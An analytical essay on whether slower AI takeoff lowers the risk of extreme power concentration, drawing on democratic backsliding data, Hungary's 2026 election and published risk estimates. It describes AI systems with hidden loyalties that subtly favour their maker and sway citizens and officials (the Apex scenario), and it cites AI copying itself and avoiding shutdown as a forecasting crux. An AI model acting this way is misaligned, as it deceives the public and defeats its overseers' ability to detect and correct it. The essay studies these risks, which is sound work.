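Suppose progress is now twice as fast as normal and its speed doubles every year. After five years it would be 64 times normal, and a project that had kept a six-month calendar lead would be close to 30 years of normal progress ahead. A five-year takeoff is slow compared with one lasting several months, but it could still end with a lead as large as the one Kokotajlo considers decisive. Preventing that would require rivals to shorten the calendar lead during those five years, or progress to level off well before reaching such speeds.

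### Less sudden risk to replace

In the first illustrative example, a slower takeoff cut the sudden risk from 25% to 5%. If decisive leads often survive slow takeoffs, the sudden risk might fall only to 15%. A rise in gradual capture would then need to be only half as large to offset the drop, but the total risk also depends on why gradual capture is more likely in a slow world. The table compares three slow worlds with the fast world, where the total risk is 30%.

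| Slow world | Sudden risk | Gradual risk | Total risk | Offset ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals catch up, as in the original example | 5% | 20% | 25% | 75% |
| A lead survives, and automation has longer to spread | 15% | 18% | 33% | 129% |
| A lead survives, and weak competition slows the handover to AI | 15% | 6% | 21% | 7% |

In the second row, extra time makes gradual capture more likely whether or not anyone is ahead. The slowdown reduces the risk of sudden seizure by less but raises the risk of gradual capture by just as much, so the total risk rises by 3 points. In the third row, gradual capture becomes more likely only when close rivals push one another to hand decisions to AI. A secure leader faces less of that pressure, so gradual capture is no more likely than in the fast world. The total risk falls by 9 points, even though the risk of sudden seizure falls by only half as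 much as expected.

Someone who doubts that slow takeoffs prevent decisive leads could therefore take either side on whether the two routes substitute for each other. The second row seems more realistic than the third, because a company with a long lead would still want to sell AI that replaces workers, and its customers would still want to buy it. The company might hurry less than one with close rivals, but it would have no obvious reason to keep people's labour valuable.

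## Whether extra time strengthens resistance or wears it down

A slower takeoff gives extra years both to people who want to concentrate power and to people who would try to stop them. Whether it lowers the total risk depends partly on which group uses the time better. There is no record of this for advanced AI, so the nearest evidence is how democracies have fared against coups and against elected leaders who dismantle them.

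### Coups and executive takeovers

More than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century, but almost none in mature democracies. Mature democracies seem to be safe mainly because soldiers there expect each other to refuse. A shortage of willing soldiers can't be the whole explanation, because a coup may need very few. 80,000 Hours notes that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and that only ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

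Democracies are less safe from their own leaders. Davidson told AXRP that Venezuela is the best case study of a complete executive takeover. It was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. In such takeovers, the head of state fills the courts and legislature with loyalists and changes the law to centralise power, and it is hard to say exactly when democracy ends.

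Venezuela also shows that one person can try both routes. Hugo Chávez led a failed military coup in 1992, went to prison, and won the presidency in an election six years later. His opponents removed him in a coup in 2002, but he returned to power within two days and kept it until he died. V-Dem, an institute at the University of Gothenburg that scores countries on how democratic they are, warns that irregular attempts to remove a leader like this are most likely to end in democratic breakdown. A failed coup can therefore speed up a gradual seizure of power.

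Executive takeovers can be fast. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States' score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell by 24% in 2025. Only six one-year drops anywhere since 2000 have been larger, and five of those followed military coups. Other elected governments have typically taken about a decade to do as much damage. The American score for elections hasn't fallen, but V-Dem reassesses it only in election years. If a government can weaken its checks and balances this much in a year without relying on advanced AI, gradual capture may not need a slow takeoff.

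### How often countries recover

V-Dem reported in January 2025 that 54% of democracies had avoided backsliding entirely since 1994. But where backsliding did start, democracy broke down in 41 of the 49 cases with a known outcome. Democracy returned soon afterwards in 54% of breakdowns. Successful recoveries usually came early, with the decline halted about four years after it began and reversed after about six. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no country had fully recovered from a breakdown if the decline had lasted more than ten years.

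The situation has not improved since. Nord and colleagues found that 44 countries were becoming less democratic at the end of 2025 and only 18 were becoming more democratic. Ten of those 18 were recovering from an earlier decline. Twenty-eight of the 44 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those 28 were no longer democracies.

Recoveries also tend not to last. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) looked at countries that had gone from democracy to authoritarian rule and back. Before 1994, about four-fifths kept their regained level of democracy for at least five years. Since then, nearly 90% have lost it within five years. The two exceptions, Mali and Malawi, stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

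One reason is that the old government's judges and officials stay in their posts and block reform. Another is that the new leaders find the powers they inherit useful. Hakainde Hichilema, whom Zambia's previous government had imprisoned, won the presidency in 2021 promising to restore democracy. His government decriminalised criticism of the president but later stopped opposition parties from organising and brought in intrusive laws on online speech. V-Dem classified Zambia as an autocracy again in 2025.

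Countries that are still backsliding after ten years may be the ones that were worst at resisting from the start, which could make time appear to wear resistance down in these figures even if it doesn't. Suppose half of all backsliding countries have a 20% chance of recovering each year, the other half have a 2% chance, and these chances never change. The average chance is 11% in the first year. After ten years, nearly 90% of the countries still backsliding come from the weaker half, and the average chance has dropped to about 4%, even though no country's resistance has weakened.

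V-Dem also counts its ten years from the start of the decline. A slower takeoff could add years before anyone begins to gain control through AI. Those years would probably be much more useful than the same number added after the decline had begun, because a country could use them to protect its courts and election authorities while they are still independent.

### Hungary's 2026 election

Hungary is the most important recent test. It has had the largest fall in V-Dem's index of any country now in decline, and V-Dem has classified it as an autocracy since 2018. Viktor Orbán had governed since 2010, well past the ten-year mark, when he lost the election of 12 April 2026. Political Capital (2026) reports that Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 53.2% of the vote on a record turnout of 79.56%. Under Hungary's electoral system, that gave Tisza 141 of the 199 seats, enough to change the constitution.

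Voters did this even though the ruling party misused public office and benefited from heavily biased media, according to ODIHR's *Hungary's parliamentary elections* (2026), a statement from international election observers. But candidates could campaign freely, and voters had a real choice.

The result doesn't yet contradict V-Dem's finding, which concerns whether countries regain their earlier level of democracy. Magyar has moved quickly. Heitzer (2026), in *Ungarn*, describes him using the powers Orbán concentrated to dismantle Orbán's system, and driving loyalists, including the president, from office. Donald Tusk's coalition lacked such powers when it won in Poland in 2023. A president and a constitutional court allied with the previous government blocked many of its reforms, and in 2025 Poland's score was still below its 2015 level.

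Magyar's powers could also become the next problem. The campaign group D-Hub asks in its briefing *Breaking the Spell* (2026) whether Tisza will reform the rules that now reward it for having a majority. In *Hungary After Orbán*, de Kergolay (2026) argues that the new government should be judged by whether it builds a system that no leader can capture again.

Hungary is evidence that a public can still resist after sixteen years of democratic erosion. The opposition lost three elections to Orbán before winning the fourth. An AI takeoff lasting ten years would include at least two elections in most democracies, but one lasting ten months might include none.

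### How far the record carries over to AI

In all these cases, rulers needed other people. Davidson told AXRP that a military government in Ghana gave up power because so much of society was dissatisfied and no longer wanted to cooperate. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who refuse. It could also free an elected leader from justifying each step to a broad coalition of supporters. Hungary's voters could remove Orbán partly because officials, police and soldiers accepted the result, and automated replacements might not.

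Kulveit and colleagues argue that states extended political rights partly because they needed soldiers and skilled workers. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) adds that most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around the time of major wars. He thinks AI could remove the need for these soldiers and workers, make repression cheaper, and help autocrats process information, which has been one of their main weaknesses.

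A right may survive for different reasons than the ones that created it. Many rich democracies ended conscription decades ago, and none of them took away the vote. This is some evidence that political rights can outlast a government's need to conscript its citizens, though these governments still depend on their citizens' work and taxes.

V-Dem finds that foreign support and diplomatic pressure contributed to many recoveries, and the European Union had frozen €16.4 billion of Hungary's funds. A group that controlled the whole world would also face no outside pressure, so the record is more relevant to the early stages of capture, when one country is in trouble and others can still help.

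Past losses of democracy were also rarely permanent. 80,000 Hours points out that human dictators die, whereas a government run by AI could preserve a dictator's values indefinitely. If each period of backsliding had a 10% chance of becoming permanent, the chance that at least one of five would do so is about 41%. The repeated recoveries and relapses that Bianchi and colleagues describe would then be much more dangerous than in the past. A long takeoff allows time for more relapses, but they could also happen in the decades after a short one.

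The historical record is a reasonable guide to the first years of a slow takeoff, when governments still need people, but a poor guide to the last years. It also concerns control of single countries, and even at the height of his power, Orbán was nowhere near making all the important decisions about the future.

### The view that the routes reinforce each other

In the arguments so far, extra time either helps people resist or gives gradual capture longer to work. But if power grabs, concentrated wealth and interference with public understanding reinforce one another, as Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours suggests, gradual capture also makes a sudden seizure easier. Hadshar reports that experts disagree about which of the three matters most. She is especially worried about the combination, because a confused public would find it harder to stop power grabs or the concentration of wealth.

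Damage to public understanding is the least studied of the three, and according to the profile it probably would not lead to extreme concentration by itself. It might happen without a plan, if AI progress moved too fast for most people to follow or if training left AI advisers biased towards the companies that made them. Companies and officials could also cause it deliberately, by hiding what their systems can do or by using AI to lobby every member of Congress individually with offers of money and help with re-election.

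If this view is right, the two routes are complements, so more of one makes the other more likely. The table below shows the effect on total risk, using illustrative numbers. In a slow world, a sudden seizure succeeds 5% of the time if institutions are sound and 40% of the time if years of erosion have severely weakened them. If institutions are that weak and nobody seizes power suddenly, gradual capture follows half the time. The fast world still has a 25% risk of sudden seizure and a 5% risk of gradual capture.

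| Share of slow worlds with hollowed-out institutions | Sudden risk | Gradual risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.5% | 3% | 11.5% |
| 40% | 19% | 12% | 31% |
| 60% | 26% | 18% | 44% |

In the first row, slowing down helps a lot. In the second, it leaves the total almost unchanged, partly because most of the sudden risk has come back in a different form. In the third, sudden and gradual risk are both higher than in the fast world. The offset ratio is meaningless there, because the slowdown hasn't removed any sudden risk for gradual capture to replace.

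The profile lists the speed of AI progress among the causes of public confusion, since people with the best AI might be the only ones able to keep up. The routes could therefore reinforce each other in a fast takeoff too. The profile does not claim that slower is worse, and a slower pace raises both risks only if institutions weaken faster than they adapt during the extra years.

### A mixed path in the Apex scenario

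The 80,000 Hours story about the fictional company Apex AI shows how the three dynamics might combine. Apex never has a decisive lead. It holds only a third of the seats on the council that controls American AI but, more importantly, it supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

By 2032 the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. When the president tries to block Apex's merger with its rival Paradox, forecasts from AI systems defeat the attempt. These systems all run on Apex's architecture and subtly favour the company, which less advanced models can't detect. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger are usually consulting weaker versions of Apex's or Paradox's models, which argue persuasively that the merger serves the national interest.

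By 2035 the American economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated. Apex's executives choose not to seize control outright, but they could now do so and dictate terms to other nations, which they couldn't have done in 2029. An ambitious successor or a faction within the merged company might take that opportunity. Gradual capture would then have created a route to sudden takeover.

The scenario is presented as very stylised, and its outcome depends heavily on the assumptions that nobody outside the company can detect the bias in its AI and that nearly everyone gets advice from the same two suppliers. A slower takeoff would weaken the first assumption by letting independent auditors' models stay closer to Apex's. It might do little about the second, because customers could still settle on two suppliers over ten years, as they have in other technology markets. A longer takeoff would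 also give the council more time to become indispensable.

### What defenders could do with the time

Courts, legislatures, rival companies and voters can use the extra years too, and extreme concentration of power would hurt almost all of them. 80,000 Hours suggests giving Congress and independent auditors access to the best AI, protecting whistleblowers, and building data centres in democracies outside the United States.

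History suggests that some defenders would benefit more than others. V-Dem identifies independent courts, trustworthy elections and broad opposition coalitions as especially important to democratic recovery. Efforts to protect elections played a role in almost half of the recoveries between 2000 and 2023. Legislatures can do very little once an elected leader has begun to dismantle democracy, perhaps because that leader's party often controls them. They can be more effective against a sudden seizure of power. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, the National Assembly voted it down within hours. Better AI for legislatures might therefore do more to stop coups than to stop gradual capture.

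People who share an interest may still not act together. Bianchi and colleagues observe that pro-democracy coalitions often include people who mainly want power for themselves. The early steps towards gradual capture would also benefit many of the people who would have to resist them. More warning could even be harmful. According to 80,000 Hours, if everyone believes that everyone else is trying to take power, some may try to take it first.

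### Public and government responses in 2026

Hungary's 2026 election was a small test of whether AI persuasion can overcome resistance. ODIHR observed generative AI being used to spread domestic disinformation and discredit political opponents. *Breaking the Spell* calls Orbán's AI campaign a flop and credits Tisza's victory to grassroots organising. Magyar visited more than 700 towns and villages, and over 2,500 local groups campaigned for him. D-Hub promotes this kind of organising, so it has a reason to emphasise it. We also can't tell from Orbán's defeat how many votes the AI material won him. The result shows at most that the AI propaganda of 2026 couldn't save an unpopular government, though much more persuasive systems might.

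American voters also pushed back against the AI industry in 2026 by rejecting data centres in local votes. These votes show that people can organise against rich companies when the harms are local and easy to see. Gradual capture lacks such visible local harms, and it may lower people's bills. Developers can also respond to local bans by building elsewhere. If the bans made new data centres scarce, companies that already owned many might gain an advantage over smaller rivals.

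The White House has also obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. These could become a real check if outsiders had enough access to internal models to look for hidden loyalties, but a company can abandon a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient. The president and the heads of these companies are also among the people best placed to concentrate power, so an agreement between them is better evidence that they can cooperate than that anyone else can restrain them.

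### Observations that would tell the views apart

The easiest indicator to track is who gets advanced AI first. If courts, election authorities and opposition parties soon use models about as good as those in ministries and AI companies, extra time is probably strengthening resistance. If these groups stay years behind, or depend on systems the executive controls, extra time is probably wearing resistance down. Access alone isn't enough, since a court could have an excellent model but too few staff who know how to use it.

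It would also help to know whether people resist changes that benefit them in the short term. For example, a legislature might reject a cheap and popular AI system because one supplier would then run too much of the government, or block a merger that promised faster growth. Several such decisions would be much stronger evidence than the votes on data centres.

Hungary will be a slower test. If its democracy score returns to its 2009 level and stays there for five years, long erosion is easier to reverse than V-Dem's data suggested. If Tisza keeps Orbán's powers for itself, Hungary will look more like Zambia. Either result would be limited evidence about AI power concentration, because Hungary is one country and its government still depends on human workers and soldiers.

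It is harder to tell whether the two routes substitute for or reinforce each other. If gradual capture replaces sudden seizures, coup attempts should become rarer as wealth and information become more concentrated. If the routes reinforce each other, later attempts should succeed more often. But a lack of attempts could fit either view, because Apex's executives never attempt a seizure that would easily have succeeded.

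A better measure would be how many people must cooperate for a leader to carry out an illegal order. Governments could estimate this in exercises that trace who would have to approve the order, carry it out and keep quiet about it. If the number stayed high as AI spread, a slower takeoff would probably be giving institutions time to adapt. If it fell steadily from thousands to a few dozen, both the fast and gradual routes would be getting easier, even in years when nobody tried to seize power.

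## What the numerical estimates show

Nobody has published separate estimates of extreme power concentration for fast and slow takeoffs. The closest estimates are in the appendix to Forethought's note on timelines, which Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill published on 22 January 2026 (the newsletter version is titled *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*). They examined which arrival dates for advanced AI deserve the most attention from people trying to make it go well. That depends partly on how good the future would be if AI systems didn't take over, so each estimated the chance of avoiding several other disasters over roughly the next century.

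Taylor and MacAskill list extreme concentration first. Taylor estimates the chance of avoiding it at 76% if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 80% if by the end of 2035, and 75% if by the end of 2045. MacAskill's corresponding estimates are 80.1%, 86.5% and 80.1%. The table shows these estimates as risks.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor's risk | MacAskill's risk |
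|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 24% | 19.9% |
| 2035 | 20% | 13.5% |
| 2045 | 25% | 19.9% |

Both authors put the lowest risk at the middle date and almost the same risk at the other two, so the pattern is a shallow U.

Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates are not really independent, since the two wrote the note together and share an important input. Their estimates of the risk for 2035 differ by 6.5 points, more than the 5-point range of Taylor's own estimates across different dates.

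### Rebuilding the totals

Taylor considers two ways a decisive strategic advantage could lead to extreme power concentration. In the first, China gains the advantage, which she gives a 10%, 30% or 50% chance depending on the date, and fewer than 20 people end up in control, which she thinks would then happen about half the time. In the second, the United States gains the advantage (85%, 55% or 35%) and a coup follows (22%, 10% or 7%). Multiplying the two probabilities for each route and date gives the percentage points of risk below.

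| Date | Chinese lead | US lead and coup | Rebuilt total | Taylor's stated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5.0 | 18.7 | 23.7 | 24 |
| 2035 | 15.0 | 5.5 | 20.5 | 20 |
| 2045 | 25.0 | 2.5 | 27.5 | 25 |

The first two totals roughly match her stated risks after rounding. The third is 2.5 points too high, but she describes all the inputs as approximate, and lowering the chance of a Chinese lead in 2045 from 50% to 45% would remove the difference. Her 2045 figures contain another small mismatch, since the chances she gives of avoiding each disaster multiply to about 0.16, but the table lists the overall value of the future as 0.14.

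An American coup accounts for almost four-fifths of the rebuilt risk in 2027, but a Chinese lead accounts for about nine-tenths of it in 2045. Each route changes by 16 points or more over the period, while the total never changes by more than 7. Between 2027 and 2035, the Chinese route gains 10 points and the American route loses 13.2, so the offset ratio is 76%. Between 2035 and 2045, the Chinese route gains another 10 points, but the American route can fall by only about 3 more.

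MacAskill puts the chance that some country gets a decisive advantage at 90%, 75% and 60%. If one does, he gives the United States a 95%, 80% and 50% chance of being that country. Like Taylor, he thinks a Chinese victory would lead to extreme concentration half the time, so the Chinese route contributes 2.25, 7.5 and 15 percentage points.

For a victorious United States, MacAskill gives only a range, 10% to 20% "depending on the year". A figure of 10% in 2035 reproduces his total exactly, because 60% of 10% is 6 points, and 6 plus 7.5 is 13.5. Working backwards from his other two totals gives about 21% in 2027 and 16% in 2045. So by his numbers, a dominant United States seems to become more dangerous again after 2035, whereas Taylor expects its coup risk to keep falling. MacAskill doesn't explain the increase. It may arise because his figure covers any concentration of power inside the country,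 including gradual capture, while Taylor's covers only coups. This is speculation, but if it is right, the increase would be the only trace of gradual capture in either set of numbers.

### Separating takeoff speed from the race with China

As Taylor and MacAskill vary the arrival date, the risk from one route falls, the risk from another rises and the total hardly changes. This is weaker evidence for substitution than it first appears, because takeoff speed is only one of several things that change with the arrival date.

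In the 2027 scenario, a current American front-runner automates AI research, mostly through better software, while few governments or industries have adopted much AI. By 2035, AI at least as good as today's has had about a decade to spread. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead.

Taylor's inputs allow a rough separation of some of these changes. The second row of the table below keeps each country's chance of a decisive advantage at its 2027 level and changes only the American coup risk. The third row keeps the coup risk at its 2027 level and changes only the chances of a decisive advantage.

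| What changes with the date | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, as in Taylor's estimate | 23.7% | 20.5% | 27.5% |
| Only the risk of a US coup | 23.7% | 13.5% | 11.0% |
| Only which country gains the advantage | 23.7% | 27.1% | 32.7% |

The second row comes closest to estimating the effect of a slower takeoff, and there the total risk falls by more than half. This probably overstates the effect of speed, since Taylor attributes the decline in coup risk partly to better preparation. It also leaves out any effect of speed on who gains an advantage.

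The total stays nearly flat in Taylor's estimate because China catches up. The risk of an autocracy gaining a decisive lead replaces the risk of an American coup. Both are sudden routes, so the flat total isn't evidence that gradual capture offsets the lower risk of a coup. Someone could accept all her numbers and still think that slowing takeoff greatly reduces the danger, provided the slowdown didn't help China overtake the United States.

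That proviso may be hard to satisfy. Taylor and MacAskill expect China to gain ground because it may learn to make advanced chips itself and its companies have more time to overtake American ones. They also think a late intelligence explosion is more likely to depend on producing chips in huge numbers, and China may be better at expanding industrial production quickly. A takeoff that began in 2027 and lasted eighteen years would give China nearly as much time as one that began in 2045. But the United States would start ahead, and American companies would have much better AI than today's to help them stay ahead. A slow takeoff would therefore probably carry some of the Chinese risk of a late arrival, but nobody has estimated how much.

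The reasons for expecting China to catch up make it plausible that the American lead will shrink, but they don't show that the two countries will be level in 2045 rather than in 2035 or never.

### From a Chinese lead to a handful of rulers

The most influential number in the appendix may be the 50% chance that a Chinese advantage ends with fewer than 20 people in control. Both authors use it for all three dates, and neither explains it. For this outcome, China would have to use its lead to dominate other countries, and a very small group would have to hold power within China. If each step had a 70% chance, the combined chance would be about 50%.

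The next table shows Taylor's totals with other values.

| Chance that a Chinese advantage ends in extreme concentration | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.7% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| 30% | 21.7% | 14.5% | 17.5% |
| 50% | 23.7% | 20.5% | 27.5% |
| 70% | 25.7% | 26.5% | 37.5% |

The latest date is the safest if this input is 10%, and the earliest is the safest if it is 70%. The middle date has the lowest risk for any value between about 15% and 66%, so the U-shape holds even if the input is quite far off. The risks for 2027 and 2045 are nearly equal only if the value is close to 40%, or 50% with Taylor's lower stated total for 2045.

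The 50% estimate may be too high. Gunitsky (2026) argues in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that an autocrat who uses AI to watch or replace officials who might betray him will come to depend on the engineers who maintain the systems. Their work is too technical for him to check, so they could delay an alert or change what he sees during a crisis. In China, private companies such as DeepSeek build the most advanced models, so the party would also depend on people outside the state. Officials may also resist. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. In 2019, local governments began to scale it back under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

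This objection has less force in the case Taylor and MacAskill have in mind. Depending on engineers doesn't necessarily spread power widely, since a ruler and a dozen indispensable engineers would still number fewer than 20. Gunitsky also limits his claim to the foreseeable future, and a country with a decisive lead in AI would probably have systems able to maintain themselves. His argument is therefore better evidence about the years before an autocracy gains such a lead than about what its rulers could do afterwards.

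Other inputs matter nearly as much. Taylor put the risk of an American coup in 2027 at 22%, and few people could defend a choice between that and 17%. At 17%, her rebuilt total for that date would be 19.5%, and the earliest date would be the safest.

### Worlds without a decisive lead

Gradual capture doesn't require any country to gain a decisive advantage, yet Taylor's and MacAskill's totals come almost entirely from worlds in which one does. Taylor estimates that nobody has a decisive advantage in 5%, 15% and 15% of worlds at the three dates, while MacAskill estimates 10%, 25% and 40%. Several powers stay roughly level in these worlds, and people who believe in gradual capture worry about them most. The rebuilt totals include no risk from these worlds, and because the rebuilt 2035 total matches MacAskill's exactly, his leaves no room for any.

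Suppose instead that fewer than 20 people gradually gained control in a fifth of the worlds without a decisive lead. MacAskill's risks would become 21.9% for 2027, 18.5% for 2035 and 27.9% for 2045. The 2027 and 2045 risks would no longer be tied, because four times as many worlds lack a decisive lead in the 2045 scenario. By either author's figures, 2035 would remain less risky than 2027 unless gradual capture succeeded in about 40% of the worlds without a decisive lead in both scenarios. The threshold would be lower if capture became more likely as AI spread. If it never happened in the 2027 scenario, a chance of about 27% in the 2035 scenario would make the two risks equal.

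Taylor and MacAskill weakly expect wider use of AI before the intelligence explosion to be good overall, though they consider its effects mixed, since AI could improve government decisions or flood the public with misinformation. On the gradual-capture view, workers and officials start to lose their leverage during those same years. The two sides therefore disagree about whether early adoption is good or bad, and the appendix assumes one answer without testing it.

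The totals also apply only to futures without AI takeover, so they don't show how often takeover would pre-empt extreme concentration. Taylor and MacAskill think takeover is less likely if AI arrives later, partly because takeoff would be slower. If the chance of takeover were, for illustration, 30%, 20% and 10% at the three dates, Taylor's risk of extreme concentration across all futures would be 16.8%, 16% and 22.5%. A total that looks level when takeover futures are excluded could therefore rise when they are included, because takeover would pre-empt concentration less often at later dates. The chance of either catastrophe would still fall, from about 47% to 36% and then to 33%.

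### The 23% estimate

A newer estimate covers more routes but doesn't give separate figures by takeoff speed or arrival date. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026; posted on the forum LessWrong, with a link to a version in Forethought's newsletter) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If there were a 60% chance that both assumptions hold, worlds where they do would contribute about 14 percentage points to the total risk, and any risk in other worlds would add to that.

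Heads of government take part in the routes that make up most of the 23%. In one of the two likeliest routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI. In the other, the elected leader of a democracy teams up with a top AI company. Routes in which a company leader acts without a head of government add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could notice the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

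Taylor's three stated risks average exactly 23%, close to nonplus's estimate. But that average weights each arrival date equally for no good reason, and the two estimates use different limits and conditions. Both also rest on intuition. nonplus combines gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and gives wide ranges.

In Taylor's estimates, a Chinese lead is a fairly minor danger if AI research is certain to be fully automated by 2027, accounting for 5 points out of about 24. It becomes the main danger in her 2035 and 2045 scenarios. nonplus ranks overtaking by an autocracy among the two largest routes, and so seems either to give later dates a lot of weight or to think an autocracy could catch up sooner than Taylor does.

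A slower takeoff should most reduce the 8% risk from company leaders, because their governments would have longer to notice. If it halved this risk and changed nothing else, the total would fall from 23% to 19%. A 4-point increase in the chance of an autocracy overtaking would cancel that reduction.

The effect of speed on power grabs by heads of government is less certain. As Hadshar pointed out, a president who already commands the army may not need an intelligence explosion, but a president who needs an AI company's help gains more from an alliance with a company that is far ahead. More time would let legislatures and courts prepare for such an alliance, but it would also let the partners replace more soldiers and officials with AI. Because power grabs by heads of government are one of the two largest routes, a person's view of how speed affects them could matter more to the total than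 their view of company coups.

These routes differ by who gains control, so they don't correspond closely to sudden and gradual ones. A president or a company head could seize power in a week or entrench themselves over twenty years. If the categories don't overlap, company leaders acting alone account for 8 points and heads of government for at least 11.5, which leaves no more than about 3.5 points for everyone else. A gradual takeover by a few wealthy owners or senior officials, with no head of government among them, would have to fall within that remainder. So either nonplus considers such a takeover unlikely, or it would usually leave too many people in power to be included in the estimate.

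### How the limit affects the result

An outcome can count as extreme concentration under nonplus's limit of 25 people but not under Taylor and MacAskill's limit of 20. For example, China's Politburo had 24 members when the Communist Party chose it in 2022. If they jointly ruled the world, the outcome would meet only nonplus's definition. If power lay with the seven members of its Standing Committee, it would meet both.

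Having a limit of about 20 people at all makes a much bigger difference. Some gradual capture would fall within that limit, such as the future Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours, in which "really just a handful of people" control the political decisions that matter. But an oligarchy of several hundred people would not count as extreme concentration in either estimate. It could still count under the definition from Stead and Hobbs, which has no headcount.

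Even a fairly low rate of these broader oligarchies could change the pattern. If they arose in 5% of the 2027 worlds that avoid rule by fewer than 20 people, the combined risk for 2027 would be 27.8% by Taylor's figures. The 2035 scenario would match that risk if broader oligarchies arose in about 10% of its remaining worlds. By MacAskill's figures, the two scenarios would be equally risky at a 2035 rate of 12%. Anyone who believes that ten years of automation would greatly weaken ordinary people's bargaining position would probably expect the rate to rise at least that much from 5%.

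Taylor, however, thinks that power being concentrated among, say, 100 people is somewhat more likely at the earliest dates, because of rapid takeoff, and at the latest dates, because of a greater chance of a Chinese advantage. Raising the limit to 100 people would therefore probably preserve the U-shape in her estimates. Changing the definition would reveal more gradual capture only in the estimates of people who already expect a lot of it, so it can't settle whether gradual capture happens.

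The Forethought note does count these broader oligarchies, in a later item on its list, the chance that the people in power have good enough values to bring about an excellent future. MacAskill lowers his estimate of this chance partly because a smaller ruling group is less likely to include anyone with such values. His figures for the three dates are 16%, 19.5% and 13.7%, and Taylor's are 57%, 65% and 55%.

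Taylor and MacAskill write that extreme concentration is the main factor reducing the value of the future if AI arrives early. Yet Taylor estimates that the lower risk of extreme concentration if AI arrives in 2035 rather than 2027 makes the future only about 5% better, and MacAskill estimates 8%. In their estimates, the rulers' better values add 14% and 22%, respectively. Some of that second gain presumably comes from having more than a hundred people in power instead of thirty, so the first item alone probably understates the harm from concentration.

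Kulveit and colleagues describe a kind of gradual disempowerment that leaves no ruling group to count, so neither estimate would include it, whatever the limit. Both estimates also exclude worlds in which AI systems take control. Depending on how forecasters read the words "AI takeover", they could exclude a slow drift of decisions to AI or count it as a world where power stayed widely shared. If a slower takeoff made that drift more likely, neither the 23% nor any of Taylor's and MacAskill's figures would necessarily rise.

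## What follows for policy and for forecasting

If the total risk of extreme power concentration doesn't depend on takeoff speed, slowing AI down won't reduce that risk. There could still be other good reasons to slow down, such as having more time to make AI systems safe. Forecasters could also estimate the total risk without predicting takeoff speed.

But the risk would be just as large as before, and preventing coups would still be worthwhile. A slower takeoff can have a high offset ratio because it gives automation more time to spread. Auditing AI models for secret loyalties doesn't give automation more time, so its offset comes only from pre-emption and from any other actor it happens to strengthen. The pre-emption effect is small unless gradual capture would probably have followed anyway.

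### Choosing a measure without knowing the speed

Takeoff speed can also determine which measure is best, even if it barely affects total risk. In the first illustrative example, sudden risk is 25% and gradual risk is 5% in the fast world, while in the slow world they are 5% and 20%. Suppose the two worlds are equally likely and a funder can afford only one measure. Measure A, perhaps audits for secret loyalties, cuts sudden risk by 40%. Measure B, perhaps a rule against one company supplying most of a government's AI advice, cuts gradual risk by 40%. Measure C cuts both by 25%. The table shows how many percentage points of risk each would remove.

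| Choice | Fast world | Slow world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure A | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Measure B | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Measure C | 7.5 | 6.25 | 6.9 |
| A or B, chosen after learning the speed | 10 | 8 | 9 |

If only A and B are available, a funder who doesn't know the speed should choose A, which saves 6 points on average. A funder who knew the speed would choose A in the fast world and B in the slow one, saving 9 points on average. The 3-point difference is the value of information, which is the average improvement from learning something before deciding. Information that wouldn't change the decision has no value in this sense.

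Measure C makes learning the takeoff speed less valuable. It saves 6.9 points without anyone knowing the speed, so finding out would add only about 2 more. If C cut both routes by a third, it would match A in the fast world and beat B in the slow one, and the funder would gain nothing by learning the speed. But C as described is the best choice only when the chance of a fast takeoff is between 24% and 63%. Above that range A is better, and below it B is.

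These figures assume that the measures cost the same. They also leave out pre-emption, which would lower A's average by about half a point but wouldn't change the ranking.

The total risk in this example differs by 5 points between the two worlds, but the funder would benefit from knowing the speed even if the totals were equal. Suppose the gradual risk in the slow world were 25%, making the total 30% in both. Learning the speed would then not change a forecast of the total. But B would reduce risk by 10 points in the slow world, so A and B would each reduce it by 6 on average, while a funder who knew the speed would reduce it by 10. Knowing the speed would therefore reduce risk by an extra 4 points, a larger gain than when the totals differed.

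### Ranking cruxes by how much they change beliefs

Forecasters also use "value of information" to mean how much learning the answer to a question is expected to change someone's belief. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute, used this measure to rank cruxes, the questions whose answers would change participants' minds about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. In April and May 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks looking for such questions, mostly ones with answers by 2030, in an adversarial collaboration, where people who disagree work together to find out why. Neither group had persuaded the other by the end, when the median estimate of the risk was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

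A question scores highly if its answer is uncertain and would change the person's estimate a lot. In the study's worked example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. On average, the answer would move her estimate by about 5.6 points. The researchers scored changes on a logarithmic scale rather than in percentage points, because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

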